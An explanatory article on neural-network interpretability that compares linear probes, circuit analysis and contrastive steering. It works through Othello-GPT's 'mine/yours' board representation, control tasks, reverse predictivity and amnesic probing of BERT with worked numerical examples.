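# Linear probes, circuit analysis and contrastive steering: what each needs from the researcher and what it can find

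## What are researchers looking for inside a network?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. People design the training procedure but don't write the rules that training leaves in the network's parameters, so researchers have to work them out by examining the numbers the network computes as it runs. Much of this work is a search for features, which are things the network represents internally, such as a passage being in French or a statement being false. Three common methods start from something a person already knows. A linear probe starts from labelled examples of a concept, a circuit analysis from a hypothesis about a mechanism, and contrastive steering from paired examples that differ in the concept. This makes it easy to direct the methods at a chosen target, but a search that starts from a named concept may find only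 that concept.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a series of stages, or layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers treat an activation as a vector, an arrow in a space with one axis per number. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this with a toy network of three neurons, each contributing one number. Averaging the toy network's activations over many texts about cats might give [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Real activations are longer: in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, each token has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers.

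Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer builds up these vectors by addition. Each token starts with a vector called its embedding. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the vector at each position separately. Each computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it. In the toy network, the embedding might be [0.2, 0, 0.1]. The attention heads add [0.5, 0, 0.1] and the MLP adds [0.1, 0, 0.15], for a total of [0.8, 0, 0.35].

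This running vector is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), shows that, apart from a rescaling step, the residual stream at any layer equals the embedding plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have written up to that point. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one head's contribution or insert a vector from somewhere else, and the rest of the computation still runs.

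### Concepts, features and neurons

A concept is a property that a person can name. A feature is something the network represents, and it may or may not match a concept.

The concept a researcher looks for can differ slightly from the one a model represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers first trained linear probes to tell black pieces from white ones, but accuracy was only 62–75%. When they relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy at the fourth of the model's seven layers rose to 99%. The model had been tracking the board all along, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

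Researchers do not agree on what "concept" and "feature" mean. Barez and colleagues let "concept" include units of information for which people have no words, and they count something as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and causally affects it. Limiting "concept" to what people can name is more useful for comparing methods, because it distinguishes what people can name from what the network contains.

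The tidiest arrangement would be one neuron per feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. Real networks are messier. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The toy network would have the same problem if happy texts gave an average activation of [0.4, 0.5, 0.35]. The first neuron's activation would then rise for both cats and happiness, and someone watching that neuron alone could not tell which had caused the rise.

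The usual explanation is superposition. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, one for each feature. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, so the overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are active at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when features do not outnumber neurons.

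Neurons can still be a useful unit of study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, though that is still far from one neuron per concept. Studying individual axes might work better in MLPs than in the residual stream because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives each axis a computational meaning. Nothing comparable singles out the axes of the residual stream.

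### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers mostly look for directions, which are vectors in activation space along which a feature varies. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reduces the hypothesis to two properties, "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition".

Both claims are testable. In the toy network, the cat direction is [0.8, 0, 0.35] and the happy direction is [0.4, 0.5, 0.35]. If intensity is scaling, a text that is twice as strongly about cats should produce a vector close to [1.6, 0, 0.7]. If composition is addition, a text about a happy cat should produce the sum of the two directions, [1.2, 0.5, 0.7]. If it produced an unrelated vector instead, the hypothesis would be false for that pair of features.

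*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) puts the general form compactly. The activation for an input x is

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where each a is a feature's direction, each z is the strength of that feature on this input, and only a few of the z's are above zero at a time.

Recovering the z's takes some care because the directions overlap. Projecting an activation onto the cat direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, gives 0.76 for a cat text but also 0.44 for a text that is merely happy. Using the weights [1.25, −1, 0] instead gives 1 for the cat text, 0 for the happy text and 1 for the happy cat. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses the same two concepts to illustrate that a suitable probe can recover each feature exactly even when their representation vectors overlap. The best direction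 for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction in which the network writes it, which is one reason a probe and a steering vector for the same concept can point different ways.

The strong version of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, while the weak version covers only some. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as days of the week laid out in a circle, although Olah argues that a feature with several dimensions can still obey both properties. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any failure can be attributed to a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. The dataset alone can determine the outcome. They cite a set of word vectors called GloVe, which solved 75% of the analogies in one test through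 vector addition and subtraction, but fewer than 30% in a larger test.

### Reading, use and control

"The network represents this concept" may mean that a researcher can read the concept from an activation, that the network uses the information when it computes its output, or that changing the activation changes what the network does. Papers often shift from one of these meanings to another.

Reading a feature from a network requires only recorded activations. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into actions, distinguishes weak decodability from strong. A feature is weakly decodable if the readout works on new data of the same kind used to fit it. To show strong decodability, a researcher has to change the input factors the feature depends on and check that the readout changes to match.

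To learn about use or control, researchers have to interfere with a run, and they have three basic ways of doing so.

- To ablate a component is to remove its contribution, by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input.
- To patch an activation is to replace it with the activation from another run and measure the change in output.
- To add a vector is to compute h′ = h + αv at some layer, where h is the activation, v the chosen vector and α its strength, and let the run continue.

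*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of patching. A researcher runs a model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an activation, and inserts it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the output moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information about which country the prompt is about. The experiment cannot reveal information the two prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls the size of the shift an indirect effect, defined as the output measure on a normal run minus the same measure after the intervention.

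Ablation and patching mainly test whether the network uses a piece of information, because they remove or replace something the network itself computed. Adding a vector tests whether a researcher can control the network's behaviour. A vector that a researcher has built and scaled up may push the network into states it seldom or never reaches on its own, so a change in behaviour is weaker evidence about how the network normally works.

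Researchers can sometimes read a property from a network without being able to change the network's behaviour by steering. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the expertise of a model's audience was almost perfectly readable from the residual stream, yet steering along that direction had no effect on behaviour. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical failures by language models, erasing a readable direction reduced performance by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests the models were using that direction or something entangled with it. Adding a fixed vector still did not correct the failures.

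Nadaf looked for cases in which information is readable but steering fails, and mostly found the reverse. The experiment covered 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, on six models. For each task, Nadaf averaged the activations on prompts that contained worked examples, subtracted the average on prompts without them, and added the difference to the activations in new runs. To test readability, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output step to its intermediate activations. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 10 were steerable even though the lens did not recover the right answer at any layer, and only 3 were readable but not steerable. In 5 of those 10 cases, however, a small nonlinear classifier recovered the answer, so the information was present in a form that the lens missed.

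### Finding the part for a role, or the role of a part

The three methods take different things from the researcher and give different things back.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from a frozen network, each with a label for the concept | A linear classifier, whose weights form a direction, and its accuracy on new examples |
| Circuit analysis | A task the network can do, inputs that exercise it, altered inputs for comparison, and hypotheses about what the parts do | A circuit: a small part of the computation, with an account of how it carries out the task |
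| Contrastive steering | Contrast pairs: inputs meant to differ only in the concept | A steering vector, and the change in behaviour when it is added |

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to interpretability. In concept-based interpretability, the researcher starts with a role, such as representing French text, and looks for the component that fills it. In reverse engineering, the researcher first breaks the network into components, then forms a hypothesis about what each one does and tests it.

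Probes are a concept-based method. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can find only concepts that someone was already looking for and had defined well enough to label. Contrastive steering also starts from a concept the researcher has chosen, because someone has to write the pairs. Circuit analysis is partly concept-based, since a person picks the task, but which parts of the network matter and what they do can come as a surprise. The argument for reverse engineering is that it can turn up such surprises. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) turned out to use Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect and that few would have thought to probe for.

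Sparse autoencoders are the main unsupervised alternative, and they don't require researchers to choose a concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on a large collection of activations without labels. Its encoder turns each activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, and its decoder uses those numbers as weights to rebuild the activation as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises active entries, with a strength set by λ, and so drives most of z to zero. Researchers hope that a dictionary that can rebuild any activation from a handful of directions will contain the directions the network itself uses. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such entries,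 including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. After training, a person or another model names each entry by looking at the texts on which it is most active and deciding what they have in common. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cautions that an entry with a clear name may still have no causal role. The dictionary also depends on which texts researchers use to produce the activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

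## How does a linear probe work, and why do the labels matter?

The mathematics of a linear probe is simple, but choosing the labels is harder. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes the probe as a supervised method to find directions for "classes of interest", so the result depends on which classes the researcher picks. In the well-studied case of Othello, probes read the board far better once the labels were "mine" and "yours".

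### Fitting and testing a probe

Suppose the concept is French text. The researcher goes through four steps:

1. Collect texts in French and in other languages, and label the French ones 1 and the rest 0.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activation h at each layer, at one or more token positions.
3. Fit a separate classifier for each layer and position, using part of the data.
4. Test the classifiers on texts that played no part in the fitting.

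Researchers often take the activation from the last token. In most language models, the activation at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so one from early in the text may not contain the information yet.

The classifier computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as the activation, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the text is French. The product w · h measures how far the activation extends along the direction w. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means adjusting w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy, which for an example with label y is

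−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This penalises confident mistakes heavily. A probability of 0.99 costs 0.01 if the text really is French and 4.6 if it isn't.

In the toy network, the weights [1.25, −1, 0] separated cat texts from happy ones. Multiplying them by ten and setting b to −5 turns them into a cat probe. The probe gives a probability of 0.99 for a text about cats, 0.01 for a text that is only happy, and 0.99 for a text about a happy cat. Some researchers use the difference in means as w instead of fitting it, and many steering vectors are made the same way.

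The method in this form goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They probed image classifiers with the multi-class version, softmax(Wh + b), which has one row of weights per class and produces probabilities that add up to 1. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because a probe measures the network without changing it. The network stays frozen while the probe's weights are fitted. The fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

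At first, Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same categories that the network had learned to predict. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. The error rate fell because information about the photograph becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth, even though a later layer cannot contain more of it than the earlier layers it was computed from. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and a printout of the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person needs the picture to spot the lion quickly.

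A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't mean that the information is absent. A high score doesn't always reflect what the network has learned, either. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained, random layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Researchers use baselines such as control tasks to check for this. Probes can also overfit, since the early layers of an image network can have millions of values, enough for a probe to fit random labels. Testing on held-out data exposes overfitting, provided that data is separate from the training data. If the two sets contain different positions from the same game, for example, a probe can score well by recognising the game.

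For a yes-or-no concept, researchers often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three French texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two English ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The French text scores higher in five of the six French-English pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Accuracy can mislead when positives are rare. If 1% of texts are French, a classifier that always answers "not French" is 99% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every text the same score. AUROC also needs no cut-off, so it doesn't depend on b and tests only the direction. A probe with a high AUROC may therefore still need a new cut-off before anyone can use it as a detector.

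### What the researcher has to supply

To train a probe, a researcher needs a name for the concept, a label for every example, negative examples that rule out easy shortcuts, and enough variety to separate the concept from whatever tends to accompany it. Alain and Bengio pointed out that the labels need not be the network's own categories, and that a researcher can probe for any "factor" they choose. The negative examples and variety are easier to get wrong than the name and labels, because a probe that relies on a shortcut can score just as well on held-out data with the same flaw.

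Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked several well-known probing results by training classifiers on the wording of the inputs alone, without a language model. One result came from Chen and colleagues (2024), whose probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94–98% accuracy. Garg's classifiers reached 92–98% using short runs of words and letters. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had generated the conversations by role-playing users with a given attribute, and the users' messages made that attribute plain. The chat model may still represent these attributes, but testing for that would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal them.

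A second case involves probes for truth, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) built from sets of true and false statements. One set contains statements that one number is larger than another, and a second contains statements that one number is smaller. Using only the wording, Garg's classifiers labeled 97–99% of statements correctly within either set. A classifier trained on the "larger" statements got every "smaller" statement wrong, as expected if it had learned "the first number is bigger", which goes with truth in one set and falsehood in the other. Marks and Tegmark's probes also did badly on this transfer, with 7% accuracy on one model and 55% on a larger one, where guessing would give 50%.

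Training on both sets together removes the shortcut, because "the first number is bigger" no longer predicts the label. Probes trained this way were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation, a subject not in their training data, while Garg's wording classifier was 49% accurate. The added variety probably helped these probes more than extra examples of the same kind would have.

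### Othello-GPT

The board game Othello lets researchers study labels without these complications. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, with black moving first. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. A single move can change squares some distance from the new disc.

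In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only a list of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules, and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

Li and colleagues probed the network's activations for the state of each square (black, white or empty) to find out whether it was tracking the board. A short program can compute the state of every square from the moves, so the labels were exact and required no hand labelling. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, not far below the 26.7% on a network with random weights. When Li and colleagues used a small nonlinear network as the probe, the error fell to 1.7%. The nonlinear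 probe still got about 25% wrong on the random network, so it wasn't simply computing the board itself. They also edited the activations to match a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty". "Mine" means the colour of the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. In *othello gpt 0* (2025), a replication on a smaller board, one line of code makes this change by flipping the sign of the labels at every other move.

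The probes stayed as simple as before. Each square has three directions, one per label. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the probe projects the activation onto all three and picks the label with the highest score. With the new labels, accuracy reached 99.6%.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer Othello network and compared the two sets of labels at every layer. The table shows their results alongside those of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes, with error rates converted to accuracy.

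| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

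At every layer, a linear probe with the new labels is more accurate than a nonlinear probe with the old ones. A linear probe with the old labels stays near 75% accuracy in every layer, so probing deeper layers would not have solved the problem. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for mine, yours and empty also work on networks trained on variants of Othello, including networks that learned more than one variant at once.

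### Why colour is hard to read and "mine" is easy

The new labels, "mine" and "yours", suit the task because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving. Swapping all the colours turns black's legal moves into white's, so a network that predicts moves for both players can use one set of rules based on "mine" and "yours" instead of separate sets for black and white.

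This explains why the network might represent "mine", but not why a linear probe can't recover colour from it. A person who knows which discs are "mine" and whose turn it is can work out every colour, but the calculation is an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't compute. An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Here, a disc is white when exactly one of "this disc is mine" and "it is black's turn" is true.

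Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Suppose the network represents both along directions of their own. A linear probe that draws on them can then only compute a score of the form αm + βt + γ, where a positive score means black and a negative one means white. There are four cases:

- Mine on black's turn is black, so α + β + γ must be positive.
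- Yours on white's turn is black, so −α − β + γ must be positive.
- Mine on white's turn is white, so α − β + γ must be negative.
- Yours on black's turn is white, so −α + β + γ must be negative.

Adding the two conditions for black gives γ > 0, and adding the two for white gives γ < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights gets all four cases right.

Some weights get three of the four cases right, which would mean 75% accuracy on the discs alone. Training doesn't produce them, because it minimises cross-entropy rather than maximising accuracy. If the four cases are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with m or t on its own, so cross-entropy is lowest when α, β and γ are all zero. The fitted probe then gives every disc a 50% chance of being black.

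This predicts a probe accuracy that can be checked against the published figures. Li and colleagues report that always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 52.95%, so 47.05% of squares are empty. (A footnote in the same paper gives the error as 47%, but that must be the accuracy. The board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so over a 60-move game an average of about 34 of the 64 squares, or 53%, are occupied.) A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 47.05% + 52.95%/2 of squares, or about 74%. This figure is inferred from the papers' numbers, and none of them reports it. It is close to the 75% that both Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached up to 79.6%, and the reason for the gap is unclear.

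The small margin above 74% doesn't have to come from information about flips. Garg trained a linear classifier on a record of which player placed each disc, ignoring all flips, and it reached 76% accuracy with the black, white and empty labels. Adding Othello-GPT's activations to that record did not improve accuracy with those labels, but it raised accuracy with the mine and yours labels by 18 percentage points, to 99%.

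More direct evidence comes from Nanda's earlier blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Nanda trained one probe only on black's turns and another only on white's, using the original colour labels. Within one player's turns, colour determines ownership, and both probes were nearly perfect. Their directions were nearly exact opposites, so they cancel out when a single probe trained on all turns has to find one direction for both players.

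Nanda got the new labels from patching activations and looking at individual neurons, not from the probes. Some neurons were active on every other move. One in layer 5 responded when square D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse colours on even-numbered ones. The poor linear result had been equally consistent with a nonlinear representation and a linear representation of some other concept, and more probing for black and white could not have distinguished the two.

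Nanda and colleagues conclude that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Their example is a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The representation is linear if a researcher labels the data with squared distance, which Newton's formula uses, but nonlinear if the label is distance. So whether a network represents something linearly depends partly on the label. They also labelled the discs that the latest move had flipped, and found that linear probes could predict these labels too, although they had not expected the network to represent them.

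### What separate probes miss

Even with good labels, a set of probes doesn't show how the labelled features relate to each other. A full set of Othello probes has 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, and researchers fit each square's three directions separately from those of the other squares. The resulting probes don't connect "D4 is mine" with "D5 is mine", or record that D4 and D5 are next to each other.

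Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe whose parts all the squares share. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each of the three labels, and a linear map that turns the activation h into a grid of numbers B. The score for a given square and label is

score = rᵀ B f

To read D4, the probe combines B with D4's vector and each label vector in turn, then picks the label with the highest score. For any one square and label, the score is still a linear function of the activation, so the probe is a set of 192 linear probes constrained to share parts. "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" now have the same label vector and differ only in the square's vector.

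With 52 numbers per square and two per label, the shared probe matched the separate probes' 99% accuracy using 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. This reduction might only mean that the 192 directions contain redundancy that any form of compression would remove. To check, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg compressed the separate probes to about the same number of weights with a standard method that assumes nothing about squares or labels. The compressed probes' accuracy dropped to 85%.

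The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board, although the network's input represented squares only as arbitrary symbols. For each square, the researchers looked up the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When the researchers replaced Othello-GPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and its state, the figure was still 24%. The design of the probe and the statistics of Othello positions therefore explain part of the effect, and the rest seems to come from the network.

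When Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg changed a square's label in B and carried the change back into the activations, the network's moves changed to fit the new board. Editing with the separate probes' directions worked about as well, so the result doesn't show that the network stores squares and labels as separate parts, and they don't claim that it does. Besides labelling the squares, as they would for an ordinary probe, they had to know in advance that a board is made of squares and owners, and build that into the probe.

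## What does a probe's success or failure show?

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't justify several conclusions that researchers draw from it. They may take a high score to mean that the network learned the concept, that it uses the concept, or that the probe reads only that concept, and a low score to mean that the network doesn't represent the concept at all.

### Control tasks

A probe is trained on labels, so it may learn the task from them instead of revealing what the network learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure this. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe uses activations from ELMo, an early language model, to sort each word into one of 45 grammatical types.

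The control task gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, but a probe can still predict them by identifying the word from its activation and memorising that word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
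|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real tags. The large nonlinear probe could have reached its score mostly by memorising, so its extra 0.1 points are weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right.

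Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises a tag for each word.

A control task guards against only the shortcut it copies, and shortcuts vary with the data. In tagging, the obvious one is word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting an activation's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations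 at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its method prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, and it got 74% of random tags right. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper pointed the opposite way. The method probably scored this high because a random tag depends on the word, and the model's activations contain the word's identity. Low selectivity may therefore reflect how easy it is to tell words apart from the activations, as well as how good the probe is at memorising.

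### Random features and reverse predictivity

A probe can succeed on an untrained network even if the probe memorises nothing. A wide layer with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth quantity by taking a weighted sum of enough of them. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) tested how wide the layer has to be.

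Their simulation starts with two numbers, z₁ and z₂, drawn at random between −1 and 1. A fixed random layer turns them into 256 cosine waves, and a small network processes the result. The researchers either leave the network's weights random or train it to output z₁ and z₂. They then fit a linear probe and measure R², the share of the variation in z that the probe predicts. With random weights, R² is already close to 1 at a width of about 100, as high as in the trained network. The models that people probe usually have activations several times that long.

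To separate the two networks, Kutluozen and colleagues also run the prediction backwards. They fit a linear map from the concepts z(x) to the whole activation f(x), and measure how much of the activation it explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Here E is an average over inputs, W and μ are the weights and constant that make the error smallest, and R²_rev is the reverse predictivity. Suppose an activation has 100 unrelated numbers that all vary equally, and the first is the concept itself. A probe can read the concept perfectly, with an R² of 1, but the concept explains one hundredth of the activation's variance, so R²_rev is 0.01.

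At a width of 1,024, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a network trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.99 for one trained with it. An ordinary probe had an R² of about 1 for all three. In theory, the random network's reverse predictivity should fall towards zero as the network gets wider, but in the simulation it levelled off at 0.2. A reverse predictivity score therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a random network of the same design.

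Real image models fell between these extremes. Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes and probed DINOv3, a pretrained image model, for the positions of the people and animals in them. The probes' R² was 0.88, against 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights, though tuning the probe's regularisation raised the random model's score to 0.66. Reverse predictivity separated the trained and random models more sharply, at 0.18 against 0.02. The largest of three DINOv3 sizes had a better probe score than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but lower reverse predictivity (0.17 against 0.26). A model can therefore have a better probe score for a concept even when the concept takes up less of its representation.

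A low reverse score doesn't show that a network failed to learn a concept. In the example with 100 numbers, the concept has a direction to itself and still scores 0.01. Kutluozen and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing the score by the most that any set of the same number of concepts could explain, which is the share of variance in the activation's leading directions. That maximum is also 0.01 in the example, so the corrected score is 1, the highest possible. The correction helps less with superposition, where a feature that is seldom active accounts for little variance even if the network relies on it. On two standard image datasets, the pretrained model beat the random one on ordinary probing but had the lower reverse score. The measure is better suited to assessing how far a chosen set of concepts dominates a representation than to detecting whether one concept is there.

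### Does the network use what the probe reads?

A network can carry information that it never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network uses particular information by removing that information and checking whether the network's behaviour got worse. The network was BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

To remove a concept, they first train a linear probe for it, then subtract the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction w:

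h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Since w · h′ is always zero, that probe now gives the same output for every input. A new probe may still succeed, as it does in the earlier toy network. Removing the cat probe's direction, [1.25, −1, 0], changes the cat vector from [0.8, 0, 0.35] to [0.31, 0.39, 0.35] and leaves the happy vector at [0.4, 0.5, 0.35]. A second probe with weights [−11.4, 0, 13] still gives about 1 for cat and 0 for happy. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the process, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until a new linear probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label.

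Removing any directions might harm BERT, so the researchers also removed the same number of random ones. The table shows the results for BERT's final layer, where word prediction was 94% accurate before any removal.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
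| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. Removing coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech or something closely tied to it. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which badly damages the model whichever dimensions are chosen. Across the six concepts, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal,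 though six is a small sample.

In these runs, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%. The loss was concentrated in small grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Removing phrase boundaries from the final layer still made little difference, but removing them from the middle layers did more harm. BERT may use that information in earlier layers and no longer use it by the final one, so a test at one layer can't rule out use at other layers.

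Incomplete removal makes a concept look less important than it is, because the network can still use whatever remains. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, leaving the word unmasked, probes on later layers recovered most of it, scoring only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers must have rebuilt it from something that survived, either a nonlinear trace or clues in the activations of other words. Conversely, if the deleted directions also carry other information, losing that information makes the concept look more important than it is.

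Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then checked the result with probes that were not used in the edit. An edit is complete if it gives the target concept its intended value, and selective if it leaves other concepts unchanged. This selectivity is different from the one measured with control tasks. If an edit completely removes the concept, the checking probe should assign 50% probability each to singular and plural. INLP scored only 0.33 out of 1 for completeness at the final layer, which means the probe still assigned about 83% to one of the two.

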